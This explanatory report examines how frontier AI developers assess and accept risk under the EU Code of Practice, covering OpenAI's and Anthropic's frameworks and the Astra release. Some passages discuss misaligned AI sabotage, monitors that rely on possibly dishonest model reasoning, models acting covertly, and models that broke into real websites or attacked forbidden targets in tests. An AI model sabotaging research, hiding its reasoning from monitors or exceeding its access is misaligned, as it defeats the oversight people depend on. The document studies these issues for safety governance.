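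### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of quantification argue that putting numbers on risks makes assumptions visible. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Writing down their inputs shows whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about the model's ability. Murray and colleagues add that numbers allow comparison with other industries. US aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

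Numerical estimates also let providers learn from their mistakes. If a provider predicts a tenfold rise in damage and sees no increase, it knows that its risk model needs work. Smaller effects are harder to check. Heron's baseline is 16 successful attacks a year, and chance alone would commonly move that figure by four, or $20 million in damage, so nobody could reliably detect an extra $12 million in a single year's statistics.

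The sceptics' main objection is that there is no base rate, or past frequency, for harms that have never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't even imagine all the relevant events. It points out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems that make drug risks countable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says many numerical methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly for frontier AI, although it expects some techniques to transfer.

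*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods from the insurance industry work well for harms with a clear monetary cost, but can miss risks that arise when several dangers interact. A provider could also exploit the uncertainty. Heron's provider, for example, could choose a success rate at one end of the range and present a rigorous-looking calculation in which the model adds no harm.

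A precise figure for the probability of an unprecedented disaster would be mostly guesswork, as the sceptics say, but a verbal estimate is also a guess. A provider that releases a model has judged the risk to be low enough, which commits it to some view of the probability even if it never writes one down. Expressing that view in words rather than numbers makes it harder to challenge.

How much a provider tries to quantify should therefore depend on the risk. For cybercrime, where there are many attacks a year and most of the damage is financial, a range in dollars is useful even though it is wide. For biological weapons, a provider can quantify parts of the chain of events leading to harm, such as how many more beginners complete a laboratory task with the model's help. Any overall probability would rest heavily on expert opinion, and the provider should say so. Loss of control is even harder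 to quantify because there is no baseline without AI to compare with. For that risk, a provider may learn more by describing the chain of events and stating which observations would change its assessment.

### What developers do

Developers have mostly measured models' abilities instead of estimating harm. They decide in advance which test results require extra safeguards, and add those safeguards when a model produces such results. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough.

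Anterola and colleagues quote Google's cyber threshold of September 2025, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount. OpenAI's threshold of April 2025 instead concerned what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's.

Companies can act sensibly without estimating the probability of an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But this approach gives little guidance on how much protection is needed, or on which of two risks needs more of it.

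The Code requires an estimate for every identified risk, but that may change this practice less than it seems. A single word such as "moderate" can meet the format requirement, and OpenAI's framework still provides no estimate for manipulation.

A provider that distrusts the total can still publish its chain of events, its inputs and their ranges. Outsiders could then substitute their own figures, and the provider could see where more research would help most. Heron's provider would learn that it is more urgent to measure the assisted success rate and find out whether the model is creating new attackers than to refine its estimate of the cost per attack.

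## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

By this stage Heron's provider has test results, a chain of events that could lead to harm, and an estimate such as $12 million a year in added cybercrime. To decide whether it may release the model, it also needs a rule about how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice requires the provider to write this rule itself, include it in its framework and justify it.

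### The Code's acceptance rule

The Code, as reprinted by Zacherl, requires providers to define risk tiers for each risk they identify. A tier is a level of danger defined by what a model can do, though the provider may add other measures to the definition, such as the model's propensities or the estimated harm. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe a more dangerous level than the model has reached. The provider must also say roughly which safeguards it would need at that level. It may use other criteria only for risks outside the four specified ones, and only if tiers don't suit them.

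The framework must also explain how the tiers lead to a decision, and why following them keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk needs its own justification because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The Code does not provide a method for adding risks together or set a limit for the total.

The provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable and can't foresee them becoming unacceptable soon. Otherwise it keeps the model off the market, restricts who can use it, or withdraws it while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

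The provider explains its decision in the Model Report, including the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold and whether any outsiders influenced the decision. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, so that readers can see how much the decision depends on safeguards that someone might get around.

### How a safety margin changes the answer

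The provider has to apply its criteria with a safety margin. Under the Code, the margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, or that the safeguards fail.

Suppose that Heron's provider has defined a hacking tier that a model reaches when it solves 50 percent of a set of exercises. Heron solves 38 percent. With earlier models, outsiders who had better tools raised the score by as much as 8 points after release. The provider also expects its own updates to add 6 points before the next full assessment. The figure to compare with the tier is therefore

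38 + 8 + 6 = 52 percent,

and the provider should treat Heron as having reached the tier. If it had used the average past error of 3 points instead of the worst one, the total would have been 47 percent and Heron would have stayed below. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the provider can change the result by choosing how cautious to be.

A margin for safeguards works the same way. If Heron's filters stopped 90 percent of attacks in testing, the provider might assume they will stop only 75 percent once attackers have had time to practise. The share of attacks expected to get through would then rise from 10 to 25 percent, which is two and a half times as many.

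The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models the company tested and the next danger threshold. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't support such confident predictions. In October 2024 the company replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect test results. That was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it left outsiders without a figure to check.

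### OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework under the Code is one of the few public examples of a complete set of tiers. It has three tiers for cyber offence. The last column gives the level with matching wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older voluntary policy that the company also applies.

| Tier | What the model can do | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help about as much as public sources do, or give material technical help with known methods of attack | None |
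| 2 | Remove bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High |
| 3 | With tools, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Critical |

OpenAI's tiers are clearer than a label such as "dangerous", but they are only partly measurable. Two testers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether the targets were "reasonably" defended, or how many systems count as "many". OpenAI says the tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published definitions include no probability or amount of damage.

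To place a model in a tier, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets indicative scores for them in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. After a high score, OpenAI therefore looks at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts or slower outside studies, and makes an overall judgement. When it still couldn't rule out that a model had reached the tier, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

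A company is right to strengthen safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous, because the first proof might be an attack on its customers. But stronger safeguards also block legitimate users, such as people who test their own company's defences.

A capability threshold also becomes less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. If a company can't rule out a crossing for any of its new models, the threshold no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the rest, and the company needs another way to decide how much protection each should have.

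### What High and Critical require

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it may continue developing the model if it protects it properly against theft. For High cyber capability, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

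OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security, extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including in training, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Whether this partial pause satisfied the 2025 text depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself.

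OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so a model that meets one should meet the other. But Tier 3 is the highest of the three cyber tiers, and the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would therefore have to define a fourth tier and specify the safeguards for it.

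OpenAI's thresholds also depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The argument for this is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model. The danger is that several companies could each decide that their own contribution to the risk is small, but together add a great deal to it.

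### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move to stricter safeguards. One set, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with biological weapons.

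Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic explains that it made the change because the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

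The policy still contains capability thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, the creation of new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. But the consequence of reaching a threshold has changed. For each one, Anthropic now sets out its own plans alongside a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

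The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for a model that could automate AI research. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a group backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' tendencies systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. It could do all of this and still be unable to keep out a determined state.

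Two of the three mechanisms that replace the old commitment are a public roadmap of safety goals and a set of promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had reported reaching two of them, including launching the security projects. Under the first promise, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if all the rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is the case that worries the company most. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

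Anthropic decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable mainly through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must state the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

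### How Anthropic argued that one risk is "low"

The Risk Report of August 2026 is an example of an argued judgement. It covers three threats. Its most formal argument concerns misalignment, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. Misalignment here means that something in a model's processing is unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trained it on, and could influence what the model does. This definition excludes honest mistakes. The feared result is sabotage, such as a model corrupting safety research or the training data of its successors.

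Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each part, the expected harm is

chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

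Anthropic then gives a verbal rating for each part:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in some circumstances | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

These ratings are also supported by the claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic examined are enough to represent the danger, and that the risk of somebody having deliberately built misalignment into a model is low. Anthropic concluded that the evidence would probably still justify a rating of "very low", as in February, but it chose "low" because it was less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports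 that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change.

Anthropic claims that its models have limited ability to act covertly, and acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is wrong. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without leaving a trace and of disguising their actions. A model that can hide its actions is both more likely to have undetected misalignment and harder to stop, so multiplying separate estimates of these two probabilities understates the risk.

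Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a model is good at acting covertly. If it is, the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 10 percent, and safeguards miss 90 percent of the harm. If it isn't, the figures are 0.5 percent and 27 percent. On average, the chance of misalignment is about 1 percent and safeguards miss about 30 percent of the harm. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of 0.3 percent. Calculating the two cases separately and adding them gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.27, or nearly 0.6 percent. This is about twice the result from the averages, and most of the risk comes from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely, in which the model is good at acting covertly.

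The claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe depends on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about sabotage so often that monitors would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies with an example from Anthropic's own testing. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of one evaluation, and in three cases they broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

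The monitors have known weaknesses too. They rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before acting, which is useful only if it is honest. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to the grading process in 5.1 percent of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Such exposure can train a model to write reasoning that earns a good grade, whether or not it is honest. Anthropic believes this damaged its ability to monitor that model.

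Mowshowitz nonetheless agrees with several of the claims and considers a catastrophe in the near term unlikely. He would lean towards rating the risk "medium", because he doubts that eight routes can represent everything that might go wrong. He also points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which is the main weakness of the result. Readers can follow the report's argument and challenge individual steps, which a bare threshold does not allow. But two people who agreed on every step could still choose different ratings, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Outside review can at least test the reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for that threat.

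### Withdrawn commitments and candour

Critics of the new policy object that a promise is useful mainly because others can rely on it. If someone took a job at Anthropic, or opposed stricter laws, because the company had promised to stop at certain thresholds, they had reason to feel let down when the policy changed in February. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review on LessWrong, finds little in the new text that seems likely to hold the company to anything important it wouldn't choose to do anyway. A company is also likely to find good reasons for going ahead when a release is due and competitors are close behind. Promising in advance to stop was meant to guard against this.

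Developers can also redefine a threshold without removing it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarifies that a model would not cross the threshold if it greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much. In May the company narrowed the threshold for new biological weapons to models that can replace scarce human experts. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but argues that they should need much stronger evidence to do so, especially when a decision is pending, and that they should sometimes accept the drawbacks of following a rule they have come to think is mistaken.

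The reply is that an unkept commitment is worse than none, because it misleads the people who rely on it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes this view on balance in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the roadmap and the Risk Reports because they make the company more transparent, but notes that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, adds that the commitment was never as firm as many people believed. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions stated that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

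That last point weakens the case for the rewrite as much as it helps it, because if the old policy already allowed for careless competitors, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the exception when needed. OpenAI's clause on rivals takes roughly this approach. The safeguards remain the default, and OpenAI has to announce any departure from them and show that the conditions for it are met. Under its new policy, Anthropic needs no exception to go ahead without the recommended safeguards. Candour is a good reason to abandon a promise that a company knows it will break, but in February 2026 Anthropic had not yet had to choose whether to break this one.

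Fixed commitments were not especially firm at other companies either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company policies before Anthropic's change. Anthropic received the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The commitments were so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

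A threshold policy also can't guarantee that the safeguards it requires are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for many conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The old policy was in force for most of that time. The public learned about the gap from the August Risk Report.

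A company could combine the two approaches by committing itself to a response at each threshold and regularly publishing an argument about the remaining risk. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic needs both in Europe, because it must define tiers and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It handles these legal duties in separate documents. The Code contains no exemption for a company whose competitors are careless, but Anthropic writes its own acceptance criteria and could try to include competitors' behaviour in them.

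### How much harm is tolerable

Tiers and verbal ratings don't determine how much harm society should accept. In the earlier example, safeguards cut the cybercrime that Heron added from $12 million a year to $6 million or $3 million, depending on how well they worked. Heron is in the same tier in all three cases because its abilities are the same. The provider can tell from the tier that Heron needs safeguards, but not whether to release it at $6 million, reduce the harm to $3 million first, or keep it off the market.

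Definitions of severe harm don't fill this gap. OpenAI's framework under the Code uses the figures mentioned earlier, 50 deaths or $1 billion. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Both definitions identify the outcomes staff should worry about, but neither document gives the highest probability of such an outcome that OpenAI would accept. Staff would need that figure to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

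Civil aviation does have one, the limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That made one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Assuming that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, the regulators divided by a hundred to get the limit for each:

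1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The assumption of a hundred failures was a round number, and engineers can't observe a billion hours of flight before an aircraft enters service, so they have to combine component tests with calculation. But unlike AI tiers, the limit starts from a total risk that the public had in effect been living with and gives each part of the aircraft a share. A manufacturer can't raise its share on the grounds that a rival builds worse aircraft.

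A regulator could try the same for AI. Suppose it tolerated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-caused disaster of a certain size. If it divided that equally among ten leading developers with four risks each, the limit for each risk at each developer would be 1 in 40,000 per year. This would also address part of Anthropic's worry about competitors, because every company would have a limit. But nobody has agreed on the total, there is no accident record to derive it from, and a developer could not yet show that it met such a limit.

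Numbers can still show what a verbal rating leaves out. Anthropic's August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives rough probabilities for new biological weapons. It estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that anyone then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall range is ten times higher at both ends, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

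Anthropic also notes that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects that a new weapon could be at least ten times worse. If the weapon were ten times worse, the expected damage at the top of Anthropic's range, about 0.2 percent a year, would be twice that of the COVID-19 example. At the bottom of the range, it would be 400 times smaller than at the top. These figures appear to describe the whole threat, not the part that Anthropic's models add once safeguards are in place. Anthropic rates its biological risk as low but not negligible, which gives readers little indication that the range for the whole threat extends to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

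Choosing an acceptable level of risk means judging who should bear which risks, and for now the providers make that judgement. Anthropic asks whether the benefits of its work justify the risks, and in August it concluded that they did, citing among other things its safety research and the example it sets for other companies. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these arguments but notes that the company can't be objective about them. Its shareholders and customers receive much of the benefit, while the victims of a pandemic or a ransomware attack may never have used its models. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

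In Europe the AI Office could begin to do this without new legislation, because signatories have to send it a justification of the risks they accept. It could start with cybercrime, where victims report losses in money, and ask each provider how many dollars of added damage a year it considers acceptable and why. The answers would probably differ widely, and a provider that tolerated ten times as much damage as its competitors would have to explain the difference.

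## Fitting the assessment into product and business decisions

Once Heron's provider has written its acceptance criteria, someone in the company has to apply them. The staff who know most about a model's risks usually don't control the launch date, which is set by executives who usually have sales targets to meet. The Code of Practice therefore also requires providers to assign responsibilities.

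### Four responsibilities

The Code, as Zacherl reprints it, divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. It also describes a standard arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | The work | Who does it in the standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council |
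| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives who run research and product development |
| Support and monitoring | Carry out risk assessments, help the owners and check their work | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

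Executives own the risks that their work creates. The head of product therefore can't treat safety as another department's problem and has to plan for tests and safeguards from the start. Although this looks like a conflict of interest, the risk officer acts as a check on the owners and must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. If the head of product at Heron's provider were also the risk officer, she would have to advise the company on whether to postpone her own launch.

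The separation rule has gaps. A provider can replace the standard arrangement with another that suits its structure. Smaller companies need an executive to support and monitor the process, but the Code doesn't explicitly bar that executive from also running research or product. It also doesn't specify whom the risk officer reports to.

A risk officer needs staff and computing power as well as independence. Testing a model uses the same kind of chips as training the next one, so a head of research who controls the chips could leave the testers without enough of them, even without overruling the testers' decisions. The Code requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone responsible for risk. It also requires a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff report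 that they are comfortable raising concerns, pay and promotion that don't reward excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

On 28 October 2026, the Commission published guidance on this part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from DG CNECT, its department for digital policy. The guidance concentrates on the four responsibilities, where DG CNECT finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the Code by its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose, and applies the principles that duties should be proportionate and rules should have a practical effect. It also draws on other safety-critical industries, and ends with a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

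Whether the risk officer may report to the head of product depends on how one interprets the separation rule. A literal reading allows it, because reporting to someone isn't the same as doing that person's job. But that arrangement is much harder to defend if the rule's purpose is to keep the risk officer free of pressure to launch.

Assurance is probably the least familiar of the four responsibilities to young AI companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can examine controls on the model, the product built around it and the company's governance, and keep doing so as systems change. An auditor can check whether the filters shown to be necessary by biology tests are switched on, without repeating the tests. Such a check might have shortened the roughly 11 months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for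 many contractors' conversations.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI staff first compile a Capabilities Report with the test results. If the model has reached a threshold, they add a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could still occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

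Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the advisory group depends on the leadership it advises, which appoints its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This makes it clear who is accountable for a launch, but it means only the board can stop one, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve a launch beforehand.

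For the EU, OpenAI's compliance framework gives oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is legally the provider there. The framework doesn't specify whether these directors could keep a model out of Europe after the parent company had approved it. It mentions legal and compliance reviews, but no chief risk officer or internal audit function. OpenAI may have both, since the document is only a public summary. Under the grading criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, however, a framework should set out a well-resourced risk officer, an internal audit function, a risk committee of the board and a further body outside the board.

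Anthropic has such a body in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The officer also approves relevant decisions on training and release and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Without the contract review, a sales team could promise a large customer access that the safety staff would later have to refuse. The policy doesn't bar the officer from also running research or product, although the company handles its duties under the Code in separate documents.

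The Trust learns of the decision on a Risk Report after the two executives have made it, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that exception applies. Since April 2026 the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. The board consults the Trust before changing the policy.

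Neither company therefore requires an independent body to approve an ordinary release. OpenAI's board can reverse any decision under its framework, but only if its members learn of a problem and act. Anthropic's Trust has to act in advance in just one situation. Informal scrutiny by employees may matter as much at both companies, because a chief executive who overruled the experts would have to expect colleagues to find out. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations.

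### What an assessment can change

Suppose that Heron's tests end on 9 July and, with the safety margin, put the model in the hacking tier. The company doesn't have to choose between cancelling the launch and going ahead as planned. It can change at least six things:

| Decision | Possible change | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Move it from 26 July to 6 September and improve the filters | Six weeks of sales |
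| Access | Give the full model to 50 vetted security firms and a more cautious version to everyone else | Staff to vet customers, and some lost customers |
| Price and terms | Charge more to pay for monitoring, and require resellers to verify their customers' identity | Some customers choose a rival |
| Tools | Launch without the ability to run code on outside networks | A less useful product |
| Training schedule | Hold the next large run until the test environments are more secure | A later successor |
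| Security spending | Protect the weights better and isolate the model in tests | Money and engineers' time |

An earlier warning would give the company more options. In April, after a light test, it could still design the product for staged access and tell customers what to expect. By July it has signed contracts and announced a release date, so each change means breaking a promise.

The company should settle its acceptance criteria before it knows which answer would be convenient. Otherwise, it may be tempted to rely on a misleading calculation. Suppose that the six-week delay would cost $40 million in profit, and that the better filters would cut the cybercrime Heron adds from $6 million a year to $3 million. Launching at once looks like the obvious choice on these figures, but the company would keep the $40 million while other people would suffer the extra $3 million in losses. That $3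 million is also uncertain, and would be $12 million at the top of the range in the earlier cybercrime estimate. Weighing costs and benefits isn't absurd, since customers lose something from a delay too.

### The Astra case

OpenAI faced most of these decisions with its model Astra in August and September 2026. This began a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, together with the tighter security and partial pause described earlier. A White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the US administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios, this might be the first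 time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

On 18 August OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Engineers still had to move many other jobs to more secure environments, and safety research had priority. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

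The pause is mixed evidence that a capability threshold can stop training. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. In its statement of 1 September, however, OpenAI placed the two-week pause after the incident and described its purpose as securing the training infrastructure. The training pause might therefore have happened without the threshold, although the threshold clearly led to the restrictions of 7 August.

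OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the pause or the new security. The company said monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely between tasks.

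A similar overhead could take a large share of the profit on a commercial product. Suppose Heron costs $50 to run per thousand tasks and sells for $80. Monitoring that adds 20 percent to the running cost would take $10 of the $30 margin, so the provider would have to accept a third less profit, raise the price or find a cheaper way to monitor.

The new procedure also specifies who can stop a run. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because pausing is the default, the staff on duty don't have to persuade an executive to stop an expensive run.

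OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, after confirming the Critical rating. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. It also made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher-risk.

The company warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. Someone using ChatGPT might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API would stop. A business that runs thousands of such tasks overnight would therefore need a plan for unfinished ones.

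The company supported its decision with test results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none, although the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, described earlier, were less reassuring.

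OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the conclusion of 6 August. Under the Code, about four weeks is suitable for most evaluations alone, and OpenAI also had to strengthen and test its safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a date. A company that wanted credit for a delay could make it easy to check by giving its AI regulator the planned launch date before the final tests.

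### Pressure from rivals, investors and staff

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, arguing that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might now release models on different schedules while both prepare for expected stock market listings. A company that pauses alone before a listing may have to explain to investors why a rival released its next model first.

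Both companies have written rules for taking rivals into account. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards under the competitor clause described earlier, it must share information showing that they are still more protective than the rival's.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by another company could therefore make the group more willing to accept a given level of protection. OpenAI would not have to announce anything, which makes this route less transparent than the formal clause but more convenient for the company.

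If every developer adopted a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful company could determine how far the rest lower their safeguards. Suppose one company's filters stop 50 percent of attempts at misuse and everyone else's stop 90 percent. The others could weaken theirs to stop only 55 percent and still be "more protective". OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent such a large drop, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition, while losing customers to a product with fewer restrictions.

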